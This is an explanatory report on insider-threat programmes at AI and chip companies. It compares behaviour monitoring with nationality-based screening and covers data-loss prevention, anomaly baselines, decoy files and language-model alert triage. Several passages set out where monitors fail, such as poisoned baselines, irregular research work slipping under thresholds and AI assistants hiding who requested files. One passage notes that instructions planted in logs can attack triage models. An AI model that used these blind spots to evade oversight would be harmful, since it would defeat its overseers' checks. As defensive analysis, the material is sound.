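# Insider-threat programmes at AI and chip companies: watching behaviour, screening by background, and why small firms rarely do either

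## What insiders can take from AI and chip companies, and two ways of looking for them

An insider-threat programme is the permanent staff, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and handle harm done by its own people. In the United States, the model came from government, which wanted to stop leaks of classified information. Companies that train the most capable AI models, or that design and make the chips those models run on, now have their own reasons to copy it. Some of their files and ideas cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a rival firm or foreign state could quickly put a copy to use. A company trying to find people who might hand these over can watch what its staff do or screen them by background.

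### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or secrets, including executives, contractors and temporary workers. The definition in *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who used to have access. This addition makes sense for AI research, because people who leave take what they know with them.

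Many insiders do harm without meaning to. Samsung employees reportedly gave company data to ChatGPT at least three times, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. One employee pasted in source code from a faulty semiconductor database to get help with it, and another submitted an entire meeting to get minutes. The research summary *Malicious Insider Threats* separates honest mistakes from negligence because better training may prevent mistakes, while negligence has more to do with how much people care about their work.

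Other insiders act for someone outside. Sella Nevo, who studies the theft of AI models at the American research organisation RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that recruiters usually build a story around what the person already believes rather than simply offering millions. They may tell an employee who thinks AI should belong to the public that the model will go to the public. They ask for small favours first, and once the employee has broken a few rules, they can threaten to report the employee. Some governments start with coercion instead, jailing or torturing the person's relatives. A patient state can also train its own candidate and have that person apply for the job, though Nevo said that nobody has a good idea how often this happens.

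An employee may also take files to a rival or a start-up with no spy involved. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk of the law firm Fenwick, describes a run of disputes in which companies allege that a departing employee took model secrets in the last days of the job, hid the copying and went directly to a competitor. A Wall Street Journal article of October 2026, carried by Mint, mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over such claims, and a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against an engineer who left for OpenAI. These are allegations, and companies also have commercial motives for suing people who leave.

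People who leak to the press usually want something other than money. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* lists leaking among the ways people "get even" after a missed promotion or a dismissal. Others leak because they think the public should know.

A whistleblower can look just like a leaker in the logs, opening documents outside their usual work and sending some of them out. But a whistleblower is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, often to a regulator, and the law may protect them for it. A programme that treats every disclosure as theft will eventually punish a lawful one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes whistleblower reporting and protection among its basic security measures, along with exit procedures and staff training. That seems right, because someone with a working channel inside the company has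 less reason to go outside it.

### What they can take

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In 2024, Nevo cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (word fragments) with existing weights costs less than half a cent. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's safeguards. The size of the weights helps the defender, though. The largest models' weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so nobody can memorise them, and copying them out requires a large and unusual transfer. A company can also keep them in only a few places. Under RAND's guidance, weights stay on servers and off laptops even at the second of its five security levels.

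Insiders can also take training methods and research results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are large, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The report found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

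A stolen method is less useful at first than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and good engineers to use it. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Its value depends on the method and on who gets it, and some methods lose their value once somebody else discovers them, which can happen within weeks.

Chip companies hold designs and process recipes. A design is a set of files that describe a chip's circuits and their layout. A recipe is the sequence of steps and machine settings a factory uses to turn a design into working chips. Like weights, designs are large files, but many engineers work on them every day, and a firm without its own factory has to send them to a manufacturer. Recipes are closer to ideas. A single setting fits on a slip of paper, but a whole process also depends on the experience of the people who run it, so a competitor may find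 it easier to hire those people. In his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith named the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML as targets, and expected China to go after people and manufacturing knowledge wherever it could not buy the product.

Insiders can also take information from conversations. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record conversations in an executive conference room, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The charge is unproven. OpenAI tells its staff to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to Mint. Its training also includes a scenario in which a friendly parent who asks about work at a playground is a spy. Brundage's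 *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* adds more routine information that companies need to protect, such as product plans and customer data.

This makes weights easier to guard than ideas. A company can restrict weights to a few access points and monitor those for large transfers. An idea is spread across code, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who has worked with it, and it can leak from any of them. An AI coding assistant that has read the whole codebase can also repeat part of it to someone without clearance for that project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes by which an attacker might obtain an idea. Most also apply to weights. The six that the report adds for ideas include former employees, coaxing in conversation, and watching or listening to rooms and screens. The twenty experts RAND consulted were most worried about human recruitment and careless talk, though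 this reflects their judgement rather than a count of incidents.

The main way to stop insiders taking ideas is compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. Brundage points out that this may slow research, because fewer people look at each problem.

### The parts of a programme

CISA sorts the work into defining, detecting, assessing and managing threats. In a company the job breaks down further, roughly in this order:

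1. Vetting. The company checks a person's history, finances and outside ties before hiring, and sometimes again later. This can only do so much. In the vast majority of documented cases the insider did not start out as a threat and became one over time, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities*, a US government guide.

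2. Limits on access. Fewer people with the power to copy something means fewer people whom an outsider can usefully bribe. Nevo offered a sum to show why this matters. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure of each of 50 employees, and all 50 can read the weights. The chance that none of them leaks is then only a little over one in three. The sum treats the 50 as independent and the 2% is an illustration, but it makes the case for cutting the list, or for requiring two people to act together.

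3. Monitoring. Software records what people do on company systems. Data-loss prevention inspects data on its way out and blocks or reports what breaks a rule, while behaviour analytics learns what is normal for a person or group and scores departures from it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center still rates colleagues and managers as the best sensors, provided they trust the company enough to speak up. Nevo likewise said that somebody has usually suspected something.

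4. Sorting of alerts. Most odd events have a dull explanation, such as a new project or a late deadline. Analysts look for it, and they compare notes with personnel and IT staff, because signs that look harmless one at a time can add up.

5. Investigation. A small group establishes what actually happened. It needs more than security people, since someone has to know employment law and someone has to know the employee. CISA issued guidance on putting together such mixed teams in January 2026, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes as useful well beyond the infrastructure operators it addresses.

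6. Response. This runs from a conversation to a dismissal or a call to the police. It can also mean help: the National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists financial counselling and crisis support, on the reasoning that a person in trouble may not yet have done anything wrong. Departures need particular care. When CISA revised its main guide in September 2026 it added material on hostile separations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported.

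### Conduct, characteristics and the ties in between

Behaviour-based detection means looking for insiders by monitoring what people do. Suppose an engineer normally opens a few dozen of her own project's files a week, then copies several hundred of another team's files to a personal account. A monitoring system would raise an alert, as it would for anyone else who did this.

Characteristic-based screening means refusing, restricting or further scrutinising people because of their nationality, birthplace, ethnicity or family origin. An example is a company that keeps every Chinese citizen off the team that handles model weights. The idea has support in government, where, Mint reports, several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies a national security vulnerability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include a version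 of it at their highest level of protection, which limits access to certain insights to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. This version also considers behaviour, because a clearance examines how a person has behaved, but the nationality rule decides who may apply.

Watching behaviour usually reveals nothing until someone has started to act. Background characteristics are visible on the day of hiring, but a thief shares them with many colleagues who will never steal anything, and they do not change when an honest employee decides to steal.

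The distinction between conduct and characteristics is harder to apply to ties, which are a person's links to a foreign state or a rival firm, such as payments, contracts or regular contact with officials. Prosecutors said that a Google engineer was drawing $14,800 a month from a technology company in China without telling his managers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*. The job is a tie, but hiding it is conduct, and a rule against undisclosed outside work would also catch an American with a secret salary from a firm in Texas. A passport is plainly a characteristic, because most people did nothing to get theirs.

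Relatives abroad fit neither category. An employee whose parents live under an authoritarian government has done nothing for behavioural monitoring to detect. But the family tie can matter, because a government that jails relatives to force cooperation can pressure this employee in a way it can't pressure others. Family ties also closely track birthplace, so a rule that restricts everyone with parents in China will restrict many of the same people as a rule that restricts everyone born there.

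Making everyone report is a partial solution. At their second-highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require all staff with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose any relationship that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion. Concealing such a relationship then counts as conduct, whoever does it. But the company still has to decide what to do when an employee discloses one. Telling the employee whom to call if someone threatens their family doesn't screen anyone, but taking them off the project because of that family is still characteristic-based screening. Travel raises the same difficulty, because a trip to a high-risk country is conduct, but people with parents there make such trips more often.

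Feith's testimony is largely about China, but when he lists what security at AI companies must address, he names privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and anomalous activity, and does not include nationality.

### Four measures

Comparing the two methods takes four numbers, which are easy to mix up:

- The base rate is the share of a workforce that really is stealing or leaking in a given period. Nobody knows it exactly, because thefts that nobody discovers never enter the count.
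- The detection rate is the share of those real thieves and leakers that a method flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people that it flags, or of innocent person-days, a person-day being one employee over one day. It matters which of the two a vendor quotes, since a small daily rate can reach a lot of people over a year.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who really are stealing or leaking.

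A method's detection rate is the share of thieves it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged people who are thieves. Where thieves are rare, a method can flag every one of them and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. People often miss this and take a high detection rate for high precision. The same measures apply to software and to a rule that flags staff who hold a particular passport. The rule's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent staff who hold that passport.

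## How behaviour-based detection works, from log to investigation

Suppose an engineer at a chip company downloads 42 design files in a day, when she normally downloads about 12. To detect and investigate this, the company has to record the downloads, work out that 42 is unusual for her, and tell someone who can find out why she did it. A mistake at any of these steps can let a theft go unnoticed or get an innocent engineer into trouble.

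### Collecting the records

The file server logs each time somebody opens or copies a file, recording the account, the file, the time and usually the device. Code repositories, laptops and email systems keep similar logs. Network equipment records how much data left the building and where it went, and cloud services record uploads. Door readers and cameras show who was in which room. The personnel system adds dates that matter to an investigator, such as those of a resignation or a missed promotion. Companies that give staff an internal AI assistant may also log their questions, since one question can return information that used to take an afternoon of opening files to find.

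The National Counterintelligence and Security Center uses the term "user activity monitoring" for recording what individuals do on company computers. It distinguishes this from ordinary security tools, which mostly monitor data leaving the company. It adds that the most revealing behaviour may appear on ordinary internet-connected networks rather than the most sensitive ones. An AI company that logs only the servers holding its weights would miss most of what its staff do.

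Someone then has to link each person's records, which may be filed under a badge number, a laptop and several account names. An odd pattern may show only once all of these are on one timeline. The volume of records is large. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) uses a standard set of simulated company logs covering 2,000 employees, in which logons, removable devices, files, email and web use alone account for about 79.9 million entries.

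No later stage can make up for a missing record. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a US government laboratory's review for nuclear sites, points out that software can only detect behaviour it can observe, while a colleague who knows the person may notice other things. A conversation over lunch or a remembered idea leaves no log entry. Contractors may do much of their work on their own firm's systems, so the company's logs may miss it. AI assistants create a newer gap. If an assistant opens files under its own account, the file server's log may not show which employee asked for them.

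### Fixed rules and data-loss prevention

The simplest way to use the records is to set rules and raise an alert when someone breaks one. A rule might allow only the layout team to copy layout files, or ban transfers above a certain size from the servers that hold model weights.

Data-loss prevention applies such rules to data that is about to leave the company. The software first identifies the data, which it may do by a label an employee attached to the file, a pattern such as a project name, or a resemblance to examples of confidential documents. It then checks the destination and, depending on the rule, allows, blocks or reports the transfer, or warns the sender. The tool described in Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure DLP Alert Triage Agent* covers email, chat, shared storage and employees' own devices, and ranks alerts partly by how sensitive the content is and the risk that it is leaving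 the company.

The engineer's 42 downloads would probably break no rule, because she has permission to read the files and copied them from a company server to a company laptop. If she then tried to upload them to a personal account, data-loss prevention could block the upload, which none of the statistical methods can do on their own.

Rules are also easy to explain to the person who broke one, and they treat everyone alike. But they only catch acts that somebody thought of in advance. Files that nobody labelled may get through, and an idea retyped in the employee's own words matches no pattern. A chip firm without its own factory has to send its designs out to be made, so a rule against sending designs out needs an exception from the start. If the rules are too strict, staff keep asking for exemptions, and somebody in a hurry grants them.

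### Baselines and scores

Behaviour analytics is meant for cases that nobody wrote a rule for. It scores each new day against a baseline, the record of a person's normal activity. The simplest score counts standard deviations from the average:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is today's figure, m is the average of past days, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily figures usually vary. Suppose the engineer's file counts for the last ten working days were 12, 7, 14, 12, 16, 10, 12, 17, 8 and 12. The average is 12 and the standard deviation is 3, so Tuesday's 42 files score (42 − 12) / 3 = 10. A company that investigates any score above 3 would have received an alert at 22 files.

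The software can run the same calculation against her peers. If her whole team was preparing a release that Tuesday and its members averaged 36 downloads, with a standard deviation of 5, she scores only 1.2 against them. When someone's activity is very unusual for her but ordinary for her team, the most likely explanation is that the work changed. This comparison requires colleagues who do similar work, and a specialist in a research group of four may not have any.

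A baseline also reflects what someone has been doing, whether or not they should have been doing it. If the engineer had already been taking 30 extra files a day when the monitoring began, her average would be 42 and Tuesday would score zero. Comparison with peers could still catch this. New employees have no past behaviour to compare against. Alghamdi and colleagues' system has both weaknesses, because it starts each user with no history and looks up similar past activity without labels showing which of it was malicious.

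It is even harder to set a baseline for researchers. A researcher might download 2 files on nine days out of ten, and 202 on the day he starts a new experiment. His average is 22 and his standard deviation is 60. If he later copies 190 files on his way to a competitor, his score is 2.8 and no alert goes off. An analyst could build the baseline from the median instead, which one very large day barely changes, but then every new experiment would raise an alert. Any method that allows for irregular work will also miss some theft, and AI research is among the most irregular kinds of office work.

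Baweja and colleagues recommend thresholds that a site can adjust with experience. They also warn that monitoring may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as suspicious. Even a system with no data on anyone's background can therefore burden some groups more than others, for instance if it flags a long midnight call to another time zone.

### Adding up weak signals

A theft rarely produces a single score as high as 10. More often, several signals are slightly unusual, and the software has to combine them. Suppose the engineer's downloads, printing and after-hours time in the building each score 2 on the same day, below the alert threshold of 3. If the three signals are independent, the software can add the scores and divide by the square root of 3, which gives about 3.5 and triggers an alert.

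But the signals usually aren't independent. Somebody who stays late to finish a job will also download and print more, so all three signals may come from one long evening. If each pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, the right divisor is the square root of 6, and the same three readings give a combined score of about 2.4, below the threshold. A system that wrongly assumes independence will keep flagging people who are working late to meet a deadline.

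Real products let customers control much of this arithmetic. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes a system in which a company picks the indicators, sets the threshold for each, and uses "risk score boosters" and anomaly detection to single out risky users. A risk score of 85 out of 100 in such a system would therefore depend on both measured behaviour and somebody's opinion about what matters. An analyst can't separate the two from the total alone, and should be able to see the events behind it.

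### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that nobody has a reason to open. The company gives it a tempting name, puts it where a snooper would find it, and sets an alert for anyone who accesses it. Decoys work without a baseline, because the alert means much the same whether the person normally reads ten files a day or a thousand. They are attractive for research teams, where ordinary baselines work badly, and they cost very little.

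Decoys can cause false alarms because there is usually some innocent reason to open one. People click on things out of curiosity. Backup and search software reads every file in a folder, and an AI coding assistant may do the same, which would trigger an alert under the name of the engineer using it. The security team has to exclude such programs by name, or it will learn to ignore the alerts. A decoy also has to look real without leading an honest colleague to build something on a false design.

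Decoys help most against someone exploring files outside their own work. They do little to catch a departing engineer who copies her own project's files, because she already knows which ones she wants and has no reason to open a decoy.

A related trick is to give different people slightly different versions of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its original recipient. It doesn't show how or why the copy got out, since the recipient may have forwarded it, left it on a printer, or sent it to a regulator.

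### The weeks around a resignation

Companies can narrow the search by monitoring employees more closely at certain times, usually around their departure. Some evidence supports this choice. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) drew on Carnegie Mellon University's database of insider crimes. In 48 cases of intellectual property theft, more than half of the thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving.

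To find out how long a review should reach back, they took the 26 cases with exact dates and measured the time between each person's last known theft and their departure. They then fitted a simple curve. Counting backwards from the last day of employment, each day has about a 2% chance of being the day of the last theft, provided that it hasn't already come up. The share of last thefts within d days of departure is then:

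share = 1 − (1 − 0.02049)^d

For a 60-day window, this comes to about 70%. Doubling the window to 120 days would raise it only to about 92%, and Moore and colleagues found little benefit in reviewing anything beyond roughly 130 days.

The 70% is the share of last thefts that happened inside the window, so it is the most that a perfect reviewer could find there. The researchers postponed the question of how to tell those thefts from honest work. They also acknowledged that the curve fitted the data poorly, and they had only 26 cases, all from American courts. Every one of those people had stolen before leaving and left before anyone discovered it. A company therefore can't learn much from these figures about an employee who steals for years and stays, which is what a foreign intelligence service would presumably prefer.

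Still, the idea is sensible, mainly because recording everything is cheap and having people read it is expensive, so it makes sense to read closely when there is a better chance of finding something. In the procedure that Moore and colleagues propose, staff agree when they are hired that the company may review their activity and that it owns their work. The personnel department keeps track of who has access to valuable material and tells the IT staff when one of those people resigns. The IT staff then go through that person's recent activity and report anything odd to the people responsible for the files, who help decide what to do. The company can raise the matter at the exit interview.

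Somebody who gives two weeks' notice has already used up most of a 60-day window, so much of the review has to look backwards. That only works if the company kept the logs, and it also depends on someone recording the departure. In one Microsoft policy, scoring starts when the personnel system supplies a resignation or termination date, or when the person's account is deleted. Without such a trigger, the policy can't evaluate the person unless an administrator adds them by hand. If a manager takes a week to pass on a resignation letter, scoring may start a week late. According to Microsoft, the policy covers downloads, printing, and copying to personal cloud services near the leaving date.

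Reviewing every departing employee who had access to the same material is also fairer than reviewing only those a manager has doubts about. Most people who resign have simply found another job.

### Language models that read logs and sort alerts

All of this produces more alerts than people can read, so companies and researchers have turned to language models to help, either by reading the logs directly or by sorting alerts from other software.

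The clearest company example is Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media firm. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system there that takes in email logs, browser logs, network logs and reports from security software, and has several language models vote on whether an entry is malicious. The system weights each model's vote by its test results on that kind of task. In the balanced setting, the weight is the average of the model's accuracy, precision, detection rate and one minus its false-alarm rate, multiplied by 100. The system ignores any model that scores 80 or below, and calls the entry abnormal if models with more than half of the remaining weight classify it that way. For example, if three models have weights of 90, 85 and 82 and only the strongest votes "abnormal", that vote has about 35% of the weight, so the system does not call the entry abnormal. Serious cases go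 to security engineers or specialists.

Li and colleagues, some of whom worked at the company, report that the system cut manual review by about 90%. That is a large reduction if it holds up elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many threats the system still detects. Discarding nine in ten alerts at random would reduce the work just as much, so the figure should be reported with a detection rate.

A model asked to give a verdict from raw logs tends to flag too much. Alghamdi and colleagues take a different approach to this problem by splitting the job between two models. The first fills in a fixed list of 17 risk indicators for every ten consecutive events, and the second classifies the sequence of indicators as an attack or not. In some tests, the first model also received the three most similar stretches from the same user's past, which helped the weaker model more than the stronger one. The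 indicators also give analysts a written record of what the verdict is based on.

Alghamdi and colleagues tested small open models under easier conditions than a company would face. To keep the computing manageable, they selected 9,571 runs of events, of which 46% were malicious, and took all the innocent ones from the timelines of people who were also attackers. They say that the precision they measured reflects this selection. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used artificial logs in which 1% of entries showed an insider threat, which is closer to reality but probably still a far higher share than in most companies' logs. Both projects used stand-in data because real thefts are rare and firms don't publish their logs. Models have improved a great deal since Alghamdi and colleagues ran their test, but newer models still need to be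 tested under more realistic conditions. The need to select events also suggests that, for now, companies will filter all their logs with rules and scores that need little computing, then have a language model read what is left.

Software that sorts alerts is already an ordinary commercial product. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes an agent that reviews alerts, analyses the activity behind them and puts the riskiest at the top of the analyst's list. A notice to customers, Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management* (2025), dated the agent's worldwide release to late November 2025. A later notice, Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management* (2026), announced an upgrade, rolling out between March and July 2026, that also summarises a user's risky behaviour. An administrator has to switch the upgrade on.

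AI companies can build their own tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team investigates leaks by giving the text of a news story to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system then suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. The account comes from a single unnamed source quoted by The Information, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. If the description is right, the method produces a list of people who could have known the information. Nearly everyone on such a list is innocent, and it could include a lawful whistleblower.

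Some people want to go further and have software read messages for mood. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from an American association of intelligence agencies and contractors, suggests that changes of tone could help a company tell angry employees from those who have been manipulated without knowing it, but adds that nobody should treat every disengaged employee as a threat. Tone is much weaker evidence than file transfers, because a company can verify that a file left the building but has no comparable way to verify that a curt email meant disloyalty. Baweja and colleagues say performance may be an insurmountable obstacle for software that rates how trustworthy people are, because there are so few real cases to check the ratings against.

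Most of the proposed safeguards keep a person in charge. INSA wants analysts to treat the software's output as support for a decision, not as the decision itself. Baweja and colleagues want a human to investigate every alert before anyone acts on it, and each alert to name the specific behaviour that triggered it separately from anything the software inferred. This separation matters especially with language models, which can write a fluent story from very little evidence. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of the field, lists invented details and inconsistent answers among the unsolved problems.

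Employees write some of the text in logs, so someone could try to plant instructions for the model there. RedChronos checks incoming entries for such attacks before any model reads them. Microsoft's product note *Insider Risk Management* says the company's software replaces names with pseudonyms by default and limits access by role. This should make it harder for an analyst to favour a friend or treat someone with a foreign surname more harshly.

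However, a human reviewer is a weak safeguard if they always agree with the software. Baweja and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that people rely on AI output even when it is wrong. An analyst with two hundred alerts and a confidently worded summary on each will be tempted to accept the summaries. One remedy is to have analysts check a random sample of the alerts that the software ranked low, which also shows what the software is missing.

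### Triage and the critical path

The analyst who triages the alerts first checks whether the engineer changed projects, whether the release was due, and whether the 42 files belonged to her own work. Most cases end there, ideally without anyone bothering the engineer. If the case stays open, the analyst needs information that no log contains, and consults the personnel department and the lawyers. Personnel staff may know of a grievance or a period of leave, and the lawyers know how far the law lets the company investigate, which varies a great deal from place to place.

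The best-known guide to the human side is the critical-path model, which two psychological specialists set out in the CIA's journal in 2015. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, reviewed past cases of spying, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence and found four elements that tended to build up in roughly this order:

- Predispositions are what the person brings to the job, such as a history of breaking rules, a disorder that affects judgement, trouble getting on with others, or contacts with an adversary.
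- Stressors are events that put the person under pressure. They may be financial, personal or professional, such as a death in the family or a bad performance review.
- Concerning behaviour is what colleagues can see: arguments, unexplained absences, security violations, undisclosed foreign travel.
- A poor organisational response is what the employer does or fails to do about it. Managers may ignore the signs, investigate clumsily or dismiss the person on the spot.

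The last element makes the model useful to a company, because it is the part the company controls. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose employer dismissed him for spying on executives' communications. Years later he hacked the company, and said afterwards that he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. After a violent episode involving Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave WikiLeaks a large store of classified material in 2010, the US Army took away her weapon but left her access to secrets in place.

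The model is much weaker as a method of prediction, and the paper that presents it acknowledges that the science is in its infancy. The paper cites a 2010 analysis in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they passed secrets to a foreign government. That figure is little help in deciding whom to suspect unless we also know how many loyal employees had a bad experience at work over the same years. The cases also come from people who got caught, so insiders who gave no outward sign are presumably under-represented.

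Shaw and Sellers's model seems to fit insiders who act out of resentment better than those who act under coercion or out of ambition. They write that normal, well-adjusted people don't commit hostile insider acts, which is hard to reconcile with an engineer whose relatives are in a foreign prison, or with one who wants a head start in the next job.

It also covers more than behaviour. The predispositions include family relationships with members of an adversary group, and a history of travel to, or emigration from, regions associated with adversaries. Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators might assign points to each factor and add them up. A company that did this with the full list would be scoring some of its staff on their origins, family and travel, which is screening by background. It can avoid this by considering only the stressors and the conduct, and by using even those to decide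 whom to talk to, not whom to accuse.

Software makers have adopted part of the idea. One Microsoft template uses data from the personnel system to detect security violations by users near a "stressor event". The same alert can lead a manager to call someone who has just had bad news, which is humane, or lead a company to automatically treat someone as a suspect because they were demoted, which is ugly.

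### Investigation and response

If the ordinary explanations fail, the company opens an investigation. It first saves the relevant logs before the system deletes them on schedule. A small group then works out which files were involved, where they went, and who else could have used the account, since an outsider with a stolen password looks just like the employee in the logs. The group should include someone who understands the files, because an investigator may mistake harmless documents, such as manuals, for confidential ones.

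Investigators also need to be monitored, because access to everyone's messages and movements is itself privileged access, and a manager with a grudge might want to misuse it. Baweja and colleagues recommend independent oversight of whom the system is used on, written rules for escalating a case, and review by several people with different backgrounds. An accused employee should be able to explain before anyone reaches a conclusion, though perhaps only after the evidence has been secured.

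Most responses can be much milder than dismissal. If the engineer copied the files to work from home, the company can have her delete them, confirm it in writing, and show her the approved way to do it. If she had access she didn't need, the company is at least partly at fault and can remove the access. If she knowingly broke a rule but stole nothing, a warning or a move to other work may be enough. While the facts are unclear, the company can suspend her access to one set of files and let her carry on with the rest of her job. Dismissal is sometimes right, but it doesn't end the risk. Shaw and Sellers cite one study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of critical infrastructure systems. A company should close a dismissed employee's accounts by the end of the dismissal meeting.

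The outcome depends heavily on how quickly someone reviews the alert. Suppose the engineer had resigned and her last day is Friday, but Tuesday's alert waits in a queue until the following Monday. The software flagged the right person for the right reason, but by then she has started at the new company. Her old employer could have had an awkward conversation with her on Wednesday. Now it has to send a lawyer's letter asking for the return of files that somebody else may already have read.

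## What monitoring catches, and how many innocent people it flags

Suppose a chip company employs 3,000 people, and three of them will steal something this year. Over the year, its monitoring software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent staff. Someone the software flags then has only about an 8% chance of being a thief.

### Why most flagged people are innocent

The 8% comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for working out how likely something is in the light of new evidence. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

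precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In a company of 3,000 employees, 3 of whom are thieves, the software flags 90% of the thieves, which is 2.7 on average, and 1% of the 2,997 innocent employees, which is about 30. Thieves therefore make up only about 8% of the roughly 33 people flagged. Innocent employees outnumber thieves 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

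An alert is still useful because it leaves the company with 33 people to check instead of 3,000, and a flagged employee is about 80 times as likely to be a thief as someone picked at random. But if the company fired all 33, eleven out of twelve of them would be innocent.

Catching more thieves barely improves precision. If the software flagged all three, it would rise only to 9%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 15%.

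A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per person per day flags far more innocent people over a year than a rate of 1% per person per year. With 2,997 innocent people at work, the daily rate produces about 3 false alerts a day, or 750 over a year of 250 working days. If these fell at random, about 660 different people would be flagged at least once. To flag only 30 innocent people in a year, the software would need a daily false-alarm rate of about 1 in 25,000.

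Computer security researchers have long faced this problem in software that detects outside attackers. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network with a million log entries a day and two attempted break-ins, each leaving ten entries. One entry in 50,000 is therefore part of an attack. Even if the software catches every attack, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson doubted that any method could reach 1 in 100,000 and still detect more than half of the attacks. He acknowledged that he had guessed the number of break-ins, and the result depends heavily on it. With a tenth as many, only about 17% of alerts would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

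He also expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, even if there were few enough to check. This may be the bigger danger for the chip company. One analyst can probably check three alerts a day, but after several hundred in a row turn out to be innocent, the analyst will expect the next one to be innocent too.

A company can set a rule for when to act on alerts, rather than ignoring them or acting on every one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies", which build a delay into the response to a signal. Waiting does little harm if the worst that can happen is a few more suspicious logins, but it can do serious harm if an engineer is about to leave with a copy of the model weights.

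### A second, independent check

A company can raise precision by checking flagged people in some other way. Suppose a manager who knows the work reviews the 33 cases, recognises 90% of the thieves, and wrongly suspects 10% of the innocent. That leaves about 2.4 thieves and 3 innocent people, so precision rises from 8% to 45%. The check helps this much even though the manager's error rate is ten times the software's, because the manager assesses only 33 people.

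This is easier to calculate with odds. Before any check, the odds that a given employee is a thief are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies them by d / f, which is 90 for the software, giving about 1 to 11. The manager's suspicion then multiplies them by 9, giving about 0.8 to 1. But the manager also clears one in ten of the thieves the software flagged, so the detection rate for the whole process falls from 90% to 81%.

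All of this depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently. If the manager is suspicious only because of the same large download that set off the alert, the company learns almost nothing from the second check. If the manager wrongly suspects half of the innocent people whom the software flagged, instead of a tenth, precision is only 14%. A useful check adds new information, such as whether the engineer needed those files for work.

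The same calculation applies to language models that sort alerts, such as Xiaohongshu's. If such a model discarded the alerts on 90% of the innocent people and kept those on 90% of the thieves, it would raise the chip company's precision from 8% to 45%, as the manager did. Discarding alerts at random would leave precision unchanged.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a more unusual approach in its SCITE programme, which studied "active indicators". These are pieces of information sent to the workforce that an insider might react to differently from everyone else. For example, employees might receive a hint that certain kinds of file search could attract attention. Someone searching for ordinary work reasons will probably ignore it, while a spy may stop. This reaction provides new evidence that doesn't depend on how many files the person normally opens. However,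 a nervous but honest employee may also stop, and staff would presumably lose some trust in a company that kept testing them like this.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known example of the base-rate problem in staff screening involves the polygraph, or lie detector. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used it to look for spies among its employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the expected results of testing 10,000 people, 10 of them spies.

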